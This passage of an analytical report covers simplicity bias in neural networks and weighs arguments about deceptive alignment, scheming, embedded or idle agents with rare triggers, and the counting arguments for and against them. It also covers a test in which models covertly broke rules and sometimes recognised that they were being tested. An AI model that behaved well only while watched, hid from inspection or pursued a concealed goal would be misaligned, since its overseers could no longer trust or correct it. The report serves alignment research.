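| Always true | 6.3% | 16.6% | 31.2% |
| Both inputs are true | 6.3% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Exactly one input is true | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Copy the first input | 6.3% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

In very deep machines, "always true" and "always false" each have a probability of nearly one half. Fink suggests that this kind of layering explains why neural networks favour simplicity. His calculation doesn't include training, though, and he measures simplicity by how close a function's outputs are to being all true or all false. By that measure, copying an input is as complex as checking whether exactly one of two inputs is true, because both give "true" half the time. A measure based on description length would probably rank copying as simpler.

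### How strong the bias is

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured the bias in neural networks. They used functions of seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible input combinations and therefore 2^128 possible functions. They filled a ten-layer network with random weights 100 million times and recorded the function each time. Earlier work on such functions had found that a function's probability has an upper limit of roughly

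P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity. The estimate comes from a standard compression method, applied to the list of the function's 128 outputs.

The rate of this fall matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability also halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with 100 bits of complexity would together be 32 times as probable as those with 50 bits.

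Mingard, Rees and colleagues found this near-cancellation in ordinary networks. They also weakened the bias towards simple functions by using neurons with an S-shaped response (tanh) and drawing larger random weights. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this didn't outweigh the far greater number of complex functions, and random networks mostly computed complex ones.

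They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the version with the weaker bias made many more mistakes. A learner with no bias, which picks at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than guessing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the bias and the results of training changed with it. They could also predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions from only the bias of random networks and how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

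### Gradient descent against random sampling

Mingard and colleagues, who introduced the three probabilities defined at the start of this report, compared two of them directly. They trained a network a million times, from different random starting values, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped when the network labelled all of them correctly. The network then labelled 100 new images, and they treated its pattern of labels as its function. About 10^30 patterns are possible.

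For comparison, they needed random networks that also label all 10,000 training images correctly. Finding these by random sampling would take far too long, so they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close when the average function has a probability of 10^-30. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the random draws and 97.70% of the training runs. Results were similar for pictures of clothes, film reviews and a small set of radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent.

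The remaining 2.3% of training runs hardly matter for explaining why networks do well on new data. But those runs ended at functions that never came up in a million random draws. Someone worried that one training run in a hundred might produce a dangerous system can't ignore 2.3% of runs, and agreement on the common functions doesn't show which functions those runs produce.

Mingard and colleagues also tested the infinite-width version of Wentworth's tangent-space picture, in which training only selects from functions that the starting weights make available. This version fitted less well, since the functions it found made up only 65.8% of the probability under ordinary gradient descent.

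### The design of the network sets the bias

In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and others guessed random weights, without using gradients, until they found networks that fitted the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with gradients. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues reproduced this in *Neural Redshift* (2024) with a different measure of error, but not with a network they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. To do well on new data, the guessed networks had to come from a design that rarely produces complicated functions, as well as fit the training data.

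To compare designs, Teney and colleagues filled networks with random weights and ran them on every point of a square grid, shading each point according to the output. Some designs produced smooth patches of grey, and others produced something close to television static. The researchers measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid and how well it compressed.

The result depended heavily on the type of neuron. Nearly all random networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their total input is positive, computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine neurons, deeper networks and larger weights produced much more complex functions. Layer normalization (which rescales a layer's signals) and residual connections (which let signals skip a layer) lowered the complexity. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do, raised it. The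 number of neurons per layer made no difference.

An untrained GPT-2 also produced fairly repetitive sequences, and using different neurons made them more or less repetitive. So networks don't share a single simplicity prior. Choosing a network's design is a bit like choosing the language used to measure description length, except that engineers usually choose a design for reasons other than its simplicity prior.

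Trained networks show the same preference. In one experiment, the right answer depended on the remainder after dividing a sum of whole numbers by 10, 7 or 4. ReLU networks learned the task only when the divisor was 10. With 7 and 4, they could reach perfect accuracy in training but failed on new examples. Networks with a suitable preference for complexity learned all three versions.

In another experiment, much like the maze with red doors, networks were trained on pictures of a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the right answer. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias were better at using the digit, which was the intended task. The training data were the same, so the networks' design helped determine which rule they learned.

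Most of these networks were small, and Teney and colleagues don't claim that a network's design fully determines what it learns. Gradient descent can find complex functions even in designs where random weights almost never produce them.

### The odds of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, worked with larger networks, including Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. They moved from the trained parameters in random directions and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves almost identically, and so the chance that random starting weights would land there.

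The estimate was about one in 10^360,000,000, the chance of correctly guessing 1.2 billion coin tosses. The method tends to underestimate by an unknown amount, so the true probability could be far higher. A tiny probability isn't evidence against the idea that training resembles a random draw, because every other network that predicts text equally well may be just as improbable. Once we condition on good performance, only the ratios between these networks' probabilities matter.

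Scherlis and Belrose compared two such networks in a smaller experiment with pictures. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of pictures. Both did well on the ordinary training pictures and behaved indistinguishably on them, but the poisoned network ended up in a smaller region. The difference appeared even when the researchers measured the regions using only those ordinary pictures.

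This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which extra behaviour that doesn't help with the task makes a system less probable. Scherlis and Belrose hope the method could one day help detect backdoors or scheming. But the poisoned network only made mistakes, and nothing suggests that it contained an agent. Training also easily reached the smaller region once the score rewarded it.

They call the general idea the volume hypothesis. In its strong version, training draws networks in exact proportion to their prior probability and their fit to the data, which they think is probably false for real networks. Suppose each training step halves the error in one parameter but reduces the error in another by 1%. After 20 steps, the first error is about a millionth of its original size, while the second is still 82% of its original size. A draw in the exact proportions above would not determine one parameter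 so much more precisely than the other.

They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance that training ends up in a region is proportional to the region's size, even if training doesn't sample fairly inside it. They also suggest that popular training methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, may partly undo the network's bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues found good agreement for Adam too, but on much smaller tasks.

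### One function, with and without an agent

Apart from the size of a region, these studies measure only what networks output, which doesn't show whether they contain an embedded agent.

Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 possible positions in which the game isn't over. One program plays out every possible continuation from the current position, scores the results and picks the best move, choosing the earliest square if there is a tie. Another program has a table with the same 4,520 answers. The two give the same move in every position, so they compute the same function, but only the first passes the internal-search test. The function's probability is the sum of two parts:

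P(function) = P(function, with search) + P(function, without search)

An experiment that records only moves measures the total, but not how much of it comes from networks that search. If the total is 2^-300, those networks could account for nearly all of it or almost none.

A simplicity prior over programs would favour the search. If the search takes 1,000 bits and the table about 14,000, the search is about 2^13,000 times as probable. But in a network with too few layers to play out the game, all of the probability would come from tables and rules of thumb. A bias towards simple functions is compatible with either result.

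Idle agents are even harder to detect this way, because adding one doesn't change the function at all. In the experiment with handwritten digits, a "function" was only a list of labels for 100 images. Two networks that labelled those images identically would count as having the same function, even if one of them responded strangely to a signal that none of the images contained. So even if training and random sampling agreed perfectly, we could not tell how often each kind of network occurs.

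### Whether matching the data rules out mesa-optimizers

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues propose that networks do well on new data when the complexity they are biased towards matches that of the function they have to learn. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the paper argued that this makes mesa-optimizers less likely. On this argument, a bias towards simplicity alone might favour a short, general search procedure, but a bias towards the complexity of the data would not, because a mesa-optimizer is unlikely to be about as complex as the data unless the data themselves describe an optimizer.

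Another participant replied that the result changes almost nothing. Researchers already knew that training has some bias towards simplicity, and for mesa-optimizers it doesn't matter whether that bias comes from the training method or the network's design. The complexity favoured by the bias also doesn't have to match the target's. If training always favours simpler fits, the network will end up with a function of complexity 1 if one fits the data, otherwise one of complexity 2, and so on. The training data also probably take far more bits to describe than many mesa-optimizers do, which if anything favours the mesa-optimizers.

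The reply seems right about the matching, but both sides too readily treat the complexity of a function and the length of a program as interchangeable. A few lines of code can print the digits of π, yet a standard compression method finds no pattern in them. The remainder task shows the same difference in networks. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" is a very short program, but its outputs change rapidly as the inputs change, and the networks most strongly biased towards simplicity could not learn the harder versions.

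A planner is a short program, but its outputs can vary in complicated ways. Moving one wall in a maze, for example, may change the whole route. The bias that Teney and colleagues measured could therefore work against planners on tasks that smooth functions can handle. On a task like chess, the right moves are complicated however a network finds them, so matching the complexity of the data gives no reason to expect the network to search less.

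The participant who gave the reply relied on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the regions of good solutions shape learning. The participant said the theory predicts a mixed preference for short programs and fast ones, which favours slow searches less than description length alone would. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory has limited practical use for real networks, partly because they are finite and have so many parameters.

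### Where training depends on its path

A random draw from the systems that fit the data doesn't depend on the order of the examples, but the result of training may. Suppose the data include 10,000 mazes with red doors and 100 with blue ones. A network trained on all the red doors first may build a detector for red things, then add an exception for the blue doors when they arrive. A network trained on a mix from the start may learn to recognize doors instead. Both networks could solve all 10,100 mazes and still head for different things in a new one.

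The result can also depend on when training stops. Some small networks first memorize their training examples and only much later switch to a general rule, a change known as grokking. According to the same LessWrong discussion, the number of parameters that effectively matter rises as such a network trains and falls when it makes the switch. Stopping before the switch produces a network that has memorized the examples instead of one that has learned the general rule, though both fit the training data.

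Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the parts of the network that do the task, this has a similar effect to a prior that favours small weights, so training can still be compared to a random draw there. But the earlier counts of idle agents assumed that the unused parts keep random values, and weight decay shrinks those values towards zero. If it halves an unused weight every 1,000 steps, the weight will be about a millionth of its original size after 20,000 steps, and an idle agent that was there by chance would gradually disappear.

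*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests treating the weights of a partly trained network as a mixture of a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part. The paper leaves the details to later work. If this is right, the chance of finding a pattern in random bits applies only to the random part. It is weak evidence about working agents, which would belong to the structured part.

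Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, is the kind of training that least resembles a random draw weighted by simplicity. There is no fixed set of data to condition the draw on, because the system's behaviour determines what it sees next. In a maze with a small reward near the entrance and a large one far away, a draw from all systems that score well would mostly give systems that go to the large reward. But a system in training that finds the small reward early may keep returning to it and never discover the large one.

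Developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text, so reinforcement learning doesn't start from random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues themselves say that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the initial preference for simplicity. A model that has learned to predict what people do may already have much of the machinery a planner needs, so reinforcement learning may produce a working agent much more easily than counting the agents among random networks would suggest.

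## What the counting implies for inner alignment

To be dangerous, a small agent inside a network needs a connection to the outputs, enough competence to achieve something, and a goal that conflicts with the training objective. It also has to survive the rest of training and eventually meet a situation in which it acts. Being small makes an agent more likely to arise by chance, but it helps with only some of these conditions and makes competence much less likely.

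### From existence to harm

A small agent needs nearly as much luck as a large one to arise with the right connections. The pole-balancing controller needed about 5 bits of luck for its own weights and 40 for its inputs, so halving its size would barely have improved its chances of arising with the right connections. A small agent's only advantage here is that it may need fewer inputs.

Small size limits an agent's competence most of all. A pole-balancer inside a language model could push some internal signal up or down, which might cause an odd word or a wrong answer, but it couldn't plan or scheme. A 20-bit controller is about 10^54 times as likely to arise by chance as a 200-bit planner. Even if the planner would do a trillion trillion times as much damage, controllers would account for nearly all the expected damage from agents that arise by chance. That damage would consist of occasional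 malfunctions, which networks already have for many other reasons.

A small agent that arises by chance can easily have a goal that differs from the training objective, because nothing makes the two match. But its goal is likely to be something like keeping one internal value near 0.3, which is unrelated to what people want rather than opposed to it. A serious conflict requires an agent that can affect things people care about.

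A small agent is more likely to survive further training because fewer weights have to stay intact. If later training spoils each weight with a probability of 1%, an agent that needs 10 particular weights has a 90% chance of surviving, while one that needs 1,000 has a chance of about 0.004%. A small agent can't protect itself by performing well, as a deceptive planner can, so it survives only if training doesn't change the weights it needs. This may happen if all the agent's neurons stay off on the training data.

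Finally, the agent needs an occasion to act. The dangerous case is an idle agent that responds only to a signal missing from the training data. Such a signal can still occur later, because a system may process far more inputs in use than in training. If the signal appears in one input in 10 billion, there is a 90% chance that a billion training inputs don't include it, but it should appear about 100 times in a trillion later inputs. A single neuron with a high threshold could respond that rarely. But a small agent would act whenever the signal appeared, whereas a scheming system would wait until it was likely to succeed.

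A small agent could still be competent if it used a planner and world model that the trained system already had. It might then only have to supply a new goal, which took 30 bits in the earlier example, plus 60 for connections. Random contents supply at most about 44 bits, even in a trillion-parameter model, so such an agent would appear by chance in only about one model in 70 trillion. But training has to give the planner some goal, and how likely that goal is to be bad doesn't depend on accidents in unused parts of the network.

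### Hubinger's simplicity case

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), an edited talk, Hubinger argues that training favours deceptive goals by default. He assumes that training is so varied and difficult that a system can succeed only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Several kinds of system could then behave perfectly in training, for different reasons.

He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it carefully. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible because he is afraid of hell.

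| Type of system | Why it behaves well in training | What its goal has to specify | Length (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned (Jesus) | Its own goal is the training objective | The whole training objective | 60 bits |
| Corrigibly aligned (Luther) | Its goal is to find out what the trainers want and do it | Where to find out what they want | 35 bits |
| Deceptively aligned (Pascal) | Behaving well now lets it pursue another goal later | Any simple long-term goal | 15 bits |

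With these lengths, a strict simplicity prior makes the deceptive system about a million times as probable as the corrigible one and 2^45 times as probable as the internally aligned one. The argument needs these premises:

1. All three types do equally well in training, so inductive biases decide between them.
2. All three need about the same model of the world and about the same planner.
3. The lengths of their descriptions therefore differ mainly because of their goals.
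4. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to behave well in training, so a deceptive system can have a very simple one.
5. Training favours systems with shorter descriptions.

If the training objective becomes more complicated, only the first two types need longer descriptions, so the advantage of deception grows. Hubinger accepts that a deceptive system is slower, but doubts that penalising computation would solve the problem. In a translation experiment, the smallest networks that fitted the training data did worst on new data.

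Hubinger makes a separate argument for training whose outcome depends on the path it takes. Early in training, a system picks up rough goals, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right. Perfecting such a goal takes many small corrections, each worth less than the last, and meanwhile the system learns more about the world, including what its trainers want. If gradient descent then turns the rough goal into a long-term one, the system has a reason to use everything it knows about its trainers' wishes, and its score rises at once. Hubinger thinks this path is shorter than the path to either kind of alignment. It requires a system that already plans well and understands its own training, and no small agent does both.

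Hubinger doesn't know how strong the bias towards deception is. He suggests that a bias of ten bits might be fairly easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how people train AI.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the argument from simplicity less persuasive than a plain count of goals, partly because simpler goals seem to save so few parameters. A system that understands the world already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only has to point to one of them. Carlsmith reasons that if the system has 2^50 concepts, the average pointer needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 of a model's trillion parameters.

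Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters in a trillion hardly matter. But if training weights systems by 2^-L, a difference of 50 bits makes the simpler system about 10^15 times as probable, however large both are. The experiments on simplicity bias don't settle this, because they measured the complexity of what networks compute, not of their goals.

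Carlsmith also questions the third premise, since the reasoning a schemer needs about its training and about when to defect may take extra parameters. He points out that if training strongly favours the simplest goal and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal. That might be to maximize hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins. He is sceptical of this prediction. Strong pressure for simplicity would also keep simplifying a schemer's goal after it started to deceive, so deception might not protect its original goal.

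### Strict and hazy counting

Carlsmith's own argument counts goals without asking how simple they are. It concerns systems that do well in training, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward. It might want what the trainers specified, something that closely tracks it, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current episode, the period over which training measures reward.
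3. So more schemers than non-schemers get a high reward.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't fully accept it. The argument's last step treats every individual system as equally likely, although schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them training produces. He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, we can't infer much from the number of restaurants.

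Training may easily overcome even a huge ratio of scheming to non-scheming goals, such as 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the remaining possibilities, a hundred extra steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. This works only if something in training favours non-schemers; otherwise, extra steps would not help. Carlsmith thinks training might favour them because scheming needs extra computation.

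Carlsmith is instead persuaded by a weaker version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. It gives no probability, and its force depends on our ignorance of what training favours.

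### Belrose and Pope's objections

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that similar reasoning predicts that neural networks will never generalize, because far more functions fit the training data without generalizing than fit it and generalize. A function that generalizes has to give specific answers to new questions, while one that merely fits the training data can give any answers.

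Their example is a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so after 992 training problems, more than 10^430,000,000 functions still fit the training data perfectly. Almost all of these functions are useless on new problems, but real networks still learn to add.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Elsewhere the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The probability of scheming would be one half if we counted only "the system schemes" and "it doesn't", but close to one if we counted possible goals.

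They also doubt that trained systems store their goal in a separate component that could hold any other goal just as easily. Keeping a planner general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of resources, and training on a particular task usually produces something more specialized. In their view, a "goal" is often just a compact description of what a system does.

Even an explicit inner objective may not direct the whole system. Suppose a hospital's software uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, then chooses the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the software considers more and more plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to choose ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing administrators. They put the probability that scheming emerges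 spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that a proper count should cover programs or parameter settings, not functions. A short program leaves many bits free, so there are many ways to write it. Suppose a network could learn the rule for addition with arbitrary exceptions on 100 problems. There are 19,999^100 sets of answers to those problems, or about 2^1,429, but each set takes about 1,429 bits to specify, so the lower weight of each program cancels out their greater number. If it takes another 30 bits to specify which problems are exceptions, all these programs together have only 2^-30 of the weight of the plain rule. A count weighted by simplicity therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

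The same weighting could still favour schemers. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay imagines a program that contains the words "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits are in memory. If the goal takes up 20 bits, a helpful system needs one particular setting of them, while a schemer can use almost any setting, because nearly every long-term goal gives it the same reason to behave well in training. Schemers would then outnumber helpful systems by about a million to one.

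But this comparison assumes that both systems have the same planner. Suppose instead that a helpful system can carry out requests directly, while a schemer needs 100 more bits for long-term planning and for reasoning about its training. The schemer's goal takes 20 fewer bits but its machinery takes 100 more, so it is 2^80 times less probable. The commenter replies that anyone discussing very powerful AI has already assumed that the system can plan and deceive. Both systems then include the 100 bits, and the schemer is again about a million times more probable.

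Hubinger's reply defeats the comparison with overfitting, but the argument for scheming still rests on premises that nobody has measured. The argument works best if the training tasks already require long-term planning and an understanding of training, and if the planner can take on a new goal with little added complexity. It also assumes that training doesn't penalize the extra computation that scheming requires.

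Another commenter asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The commenter also described a 2023 experiment by Langosco and others, in which a system learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would have fitted those episodes too. The reply was that this system was far too simple to scheme, so its goals had to fit the training data directly. That seems right, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about systems that can scheme.

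Carlsmith accepted that his hazy argument would once have given real weight to overfitting, and thought this would have been reasonable before anyone had tried training large networks. He returned to the example of Bob, who plays golf in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses. We learn something from this about Bob's taste in leisure but very little about his taste in food. Similarly, the success of deep learning is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. Simplicity may be what prevents overfitting, but it may also favour schemers.

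Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence of that kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices an opportunity. This is a better objection than the one about indifference because it concerns what training favours. It isn't decisive, since one short rule applied throughout, such as "do whatever best serves this goal", can produce a sharp change in behaviour.

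### The debate in 2026

A LessWrong discussion in May 2026 returned to the problem of indifference, using Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. We can't say which answer is right without knowing how the chord is chosen, and we likewise can't assign probabilities to a "random" goal without knowing how the goal is chosen.

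One participant objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of choosing among them. The reply was that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both sides agreed that counting gives some evidence and that the details of training should change the estimate greatly.

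Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares creationist arguments against evolution with claims that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. A protein is very unlikely to assemble itself from scratch, but evolution builds on what already works. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so one can fairly easily evolve into the other. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data. According to Gyges, the real equivalent of drawing a mind at random is setting up a large network without training it, and such a network almost never does anything interesting.

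This is a good reply to anyone who infers near-certain disaster from the number of possible minds, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards bad goals among the minds that training can reach. Human data contain many examples of deception, and building on what already works can preserve its faults.

### Which objections apply to embedded agents

The count of embedded agents is over parts of a system, not goals, so the objection to indifference mostly doesn't apply to it. Engineers draw a network's starting weights at random from a distribution they choose, so the probability that a given pattern appears among those weights is well defined, just as it would be for a random chord if we knew how it was drawn. For programs, the probability still depends on the programming language.

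The problem of dividing up the possibilities recurs in deciding which patterns count as agents. Including thermostats, for example, changes the total enormously. Belrose and Pope's doubts about whether systems really have goals also apply, because a random part that fits a goal-based description may not be pursuing anything. As in their hospital example, an embedded agent may also have an objective without directing the system around it. Similarly, the chess network's look-ahead sometimes found the winning move, but later layers output a different one.

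The comparison with overfitting applies only in part, because the earlier estimates counted bits and parameter settings, as Hubinger recommends, and so don't predict overfitting. But they can still mislead anyone who ignores selection. Training can build a working agent that chance almost never produces, just as people build cars even though almost every arrangement of car parts isn't a car. An idle agent contributes nothing that training could select for, so a random draw remains a reasonable model of how one arises, at least until regularization changes the unused weights.

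The count over parts is therefore better justified than the count over goals, but its result is much less alarming. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that a trillion-parameter model with random contents contains a 200-bit planner is about 1 in 10^47. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming at 1 in 1,000, which they mean as a very low figure. The planner estimate is rough, but even if the true chance were 10^40 times higher, it would still be far below 1 in 1,000.

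### Systems trained to act

As of 2026, developers create agents deliberately by training language models to use tools, write and run programs, and carry out long tasks, and by rewarding them for succeeding. Such a system already produces its own outputs, so it needs no further connection to them. Training makes it competent, and further training usually strengthens whatever helps with the tasks. Users then give it opportunities to act. The main condition for harm still in doubt is whether the system's goal conflicts with what its developers intended.

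This is why the arguments about goals matter more than the count of small agents. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes a similar distinction between kinds of training. Hubinger guessed that training a language model only to predict text would not make it deceptive, partly because prediction is a simple objective. He expected that a system that learns to act in the world would need to understand its own situation much earlier.

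Researchers test for scheming by giving a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported testing OpenAI's o3 model for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Training the model to reason about a set of rules against scheming reduced the rate of covert actions from about 13% to 0.4%. The models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, which made the improvement harder to interpret.

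These results don't show a small agent inside the model. The tests measure what the whole system does, and a covert action uses the same language, knowledge and planning as everything else the model does. Such an action could come from a complete agent with a bad goal, a model that had learned bad habits from its training data, or a model imitating a deceptive character. To show that a separate part was responsible, researchers would have to find that part, show that it passes a test for agency by itself, and change the behaviour by altering it, as they did with plans in the Sokoban networks.

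Good test results are equally weak evidence that a model contains no idle agent, because an agent that responds to one input in 10 billion would almost certainly stay inactive during a few thousand tests. A capable schemer may also recognize the test. Hubinger expects such tests to catch some early deceptive models but to stop working as models improve. He also warns that training a model against the deception the tests reveal may only make it more careful about when to deceive.

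### Removing idle parts

Developers can reduce idle parts of a learned system without being able to recognize an agent. Weight decay already shrinks the weights in these parts. Training may also put unused parameters to use, since this can raise the score, and that would overwrite whatever was there by chance.

Pruning is more direct. Suppose engineers delete 80% of a network's connections, chosen independently of where an idle agent is. An agent that needs 100 particular connections would have a 0.2^100 chance of keeping them all, or about 1 in 10^70. One that needs only five would have a chance of about 1 in 3,000. As with further training, the agents most likely to survive are the ones least able to do harm. The main drawback is that pruning can also remove rarely used skills that people want the system to keep.

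Researchers could also look for neurons that stay off on ordinary data, construct inputs that switch them on, and see how the system's behaviour changes. An agent that arose by chance could not deliberately hide from this search, though the search could still miss it because the number of possible inputs is enormous. A scheming system might try to hide, so Hubinger recommends inspecting systems early in training, before they can deceive.

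Pruning and weight decay would not reliably remove a working agent, because they spare the parts that the score depends on. If a planner with a bad goal is doing the task, they will tend to keep it.
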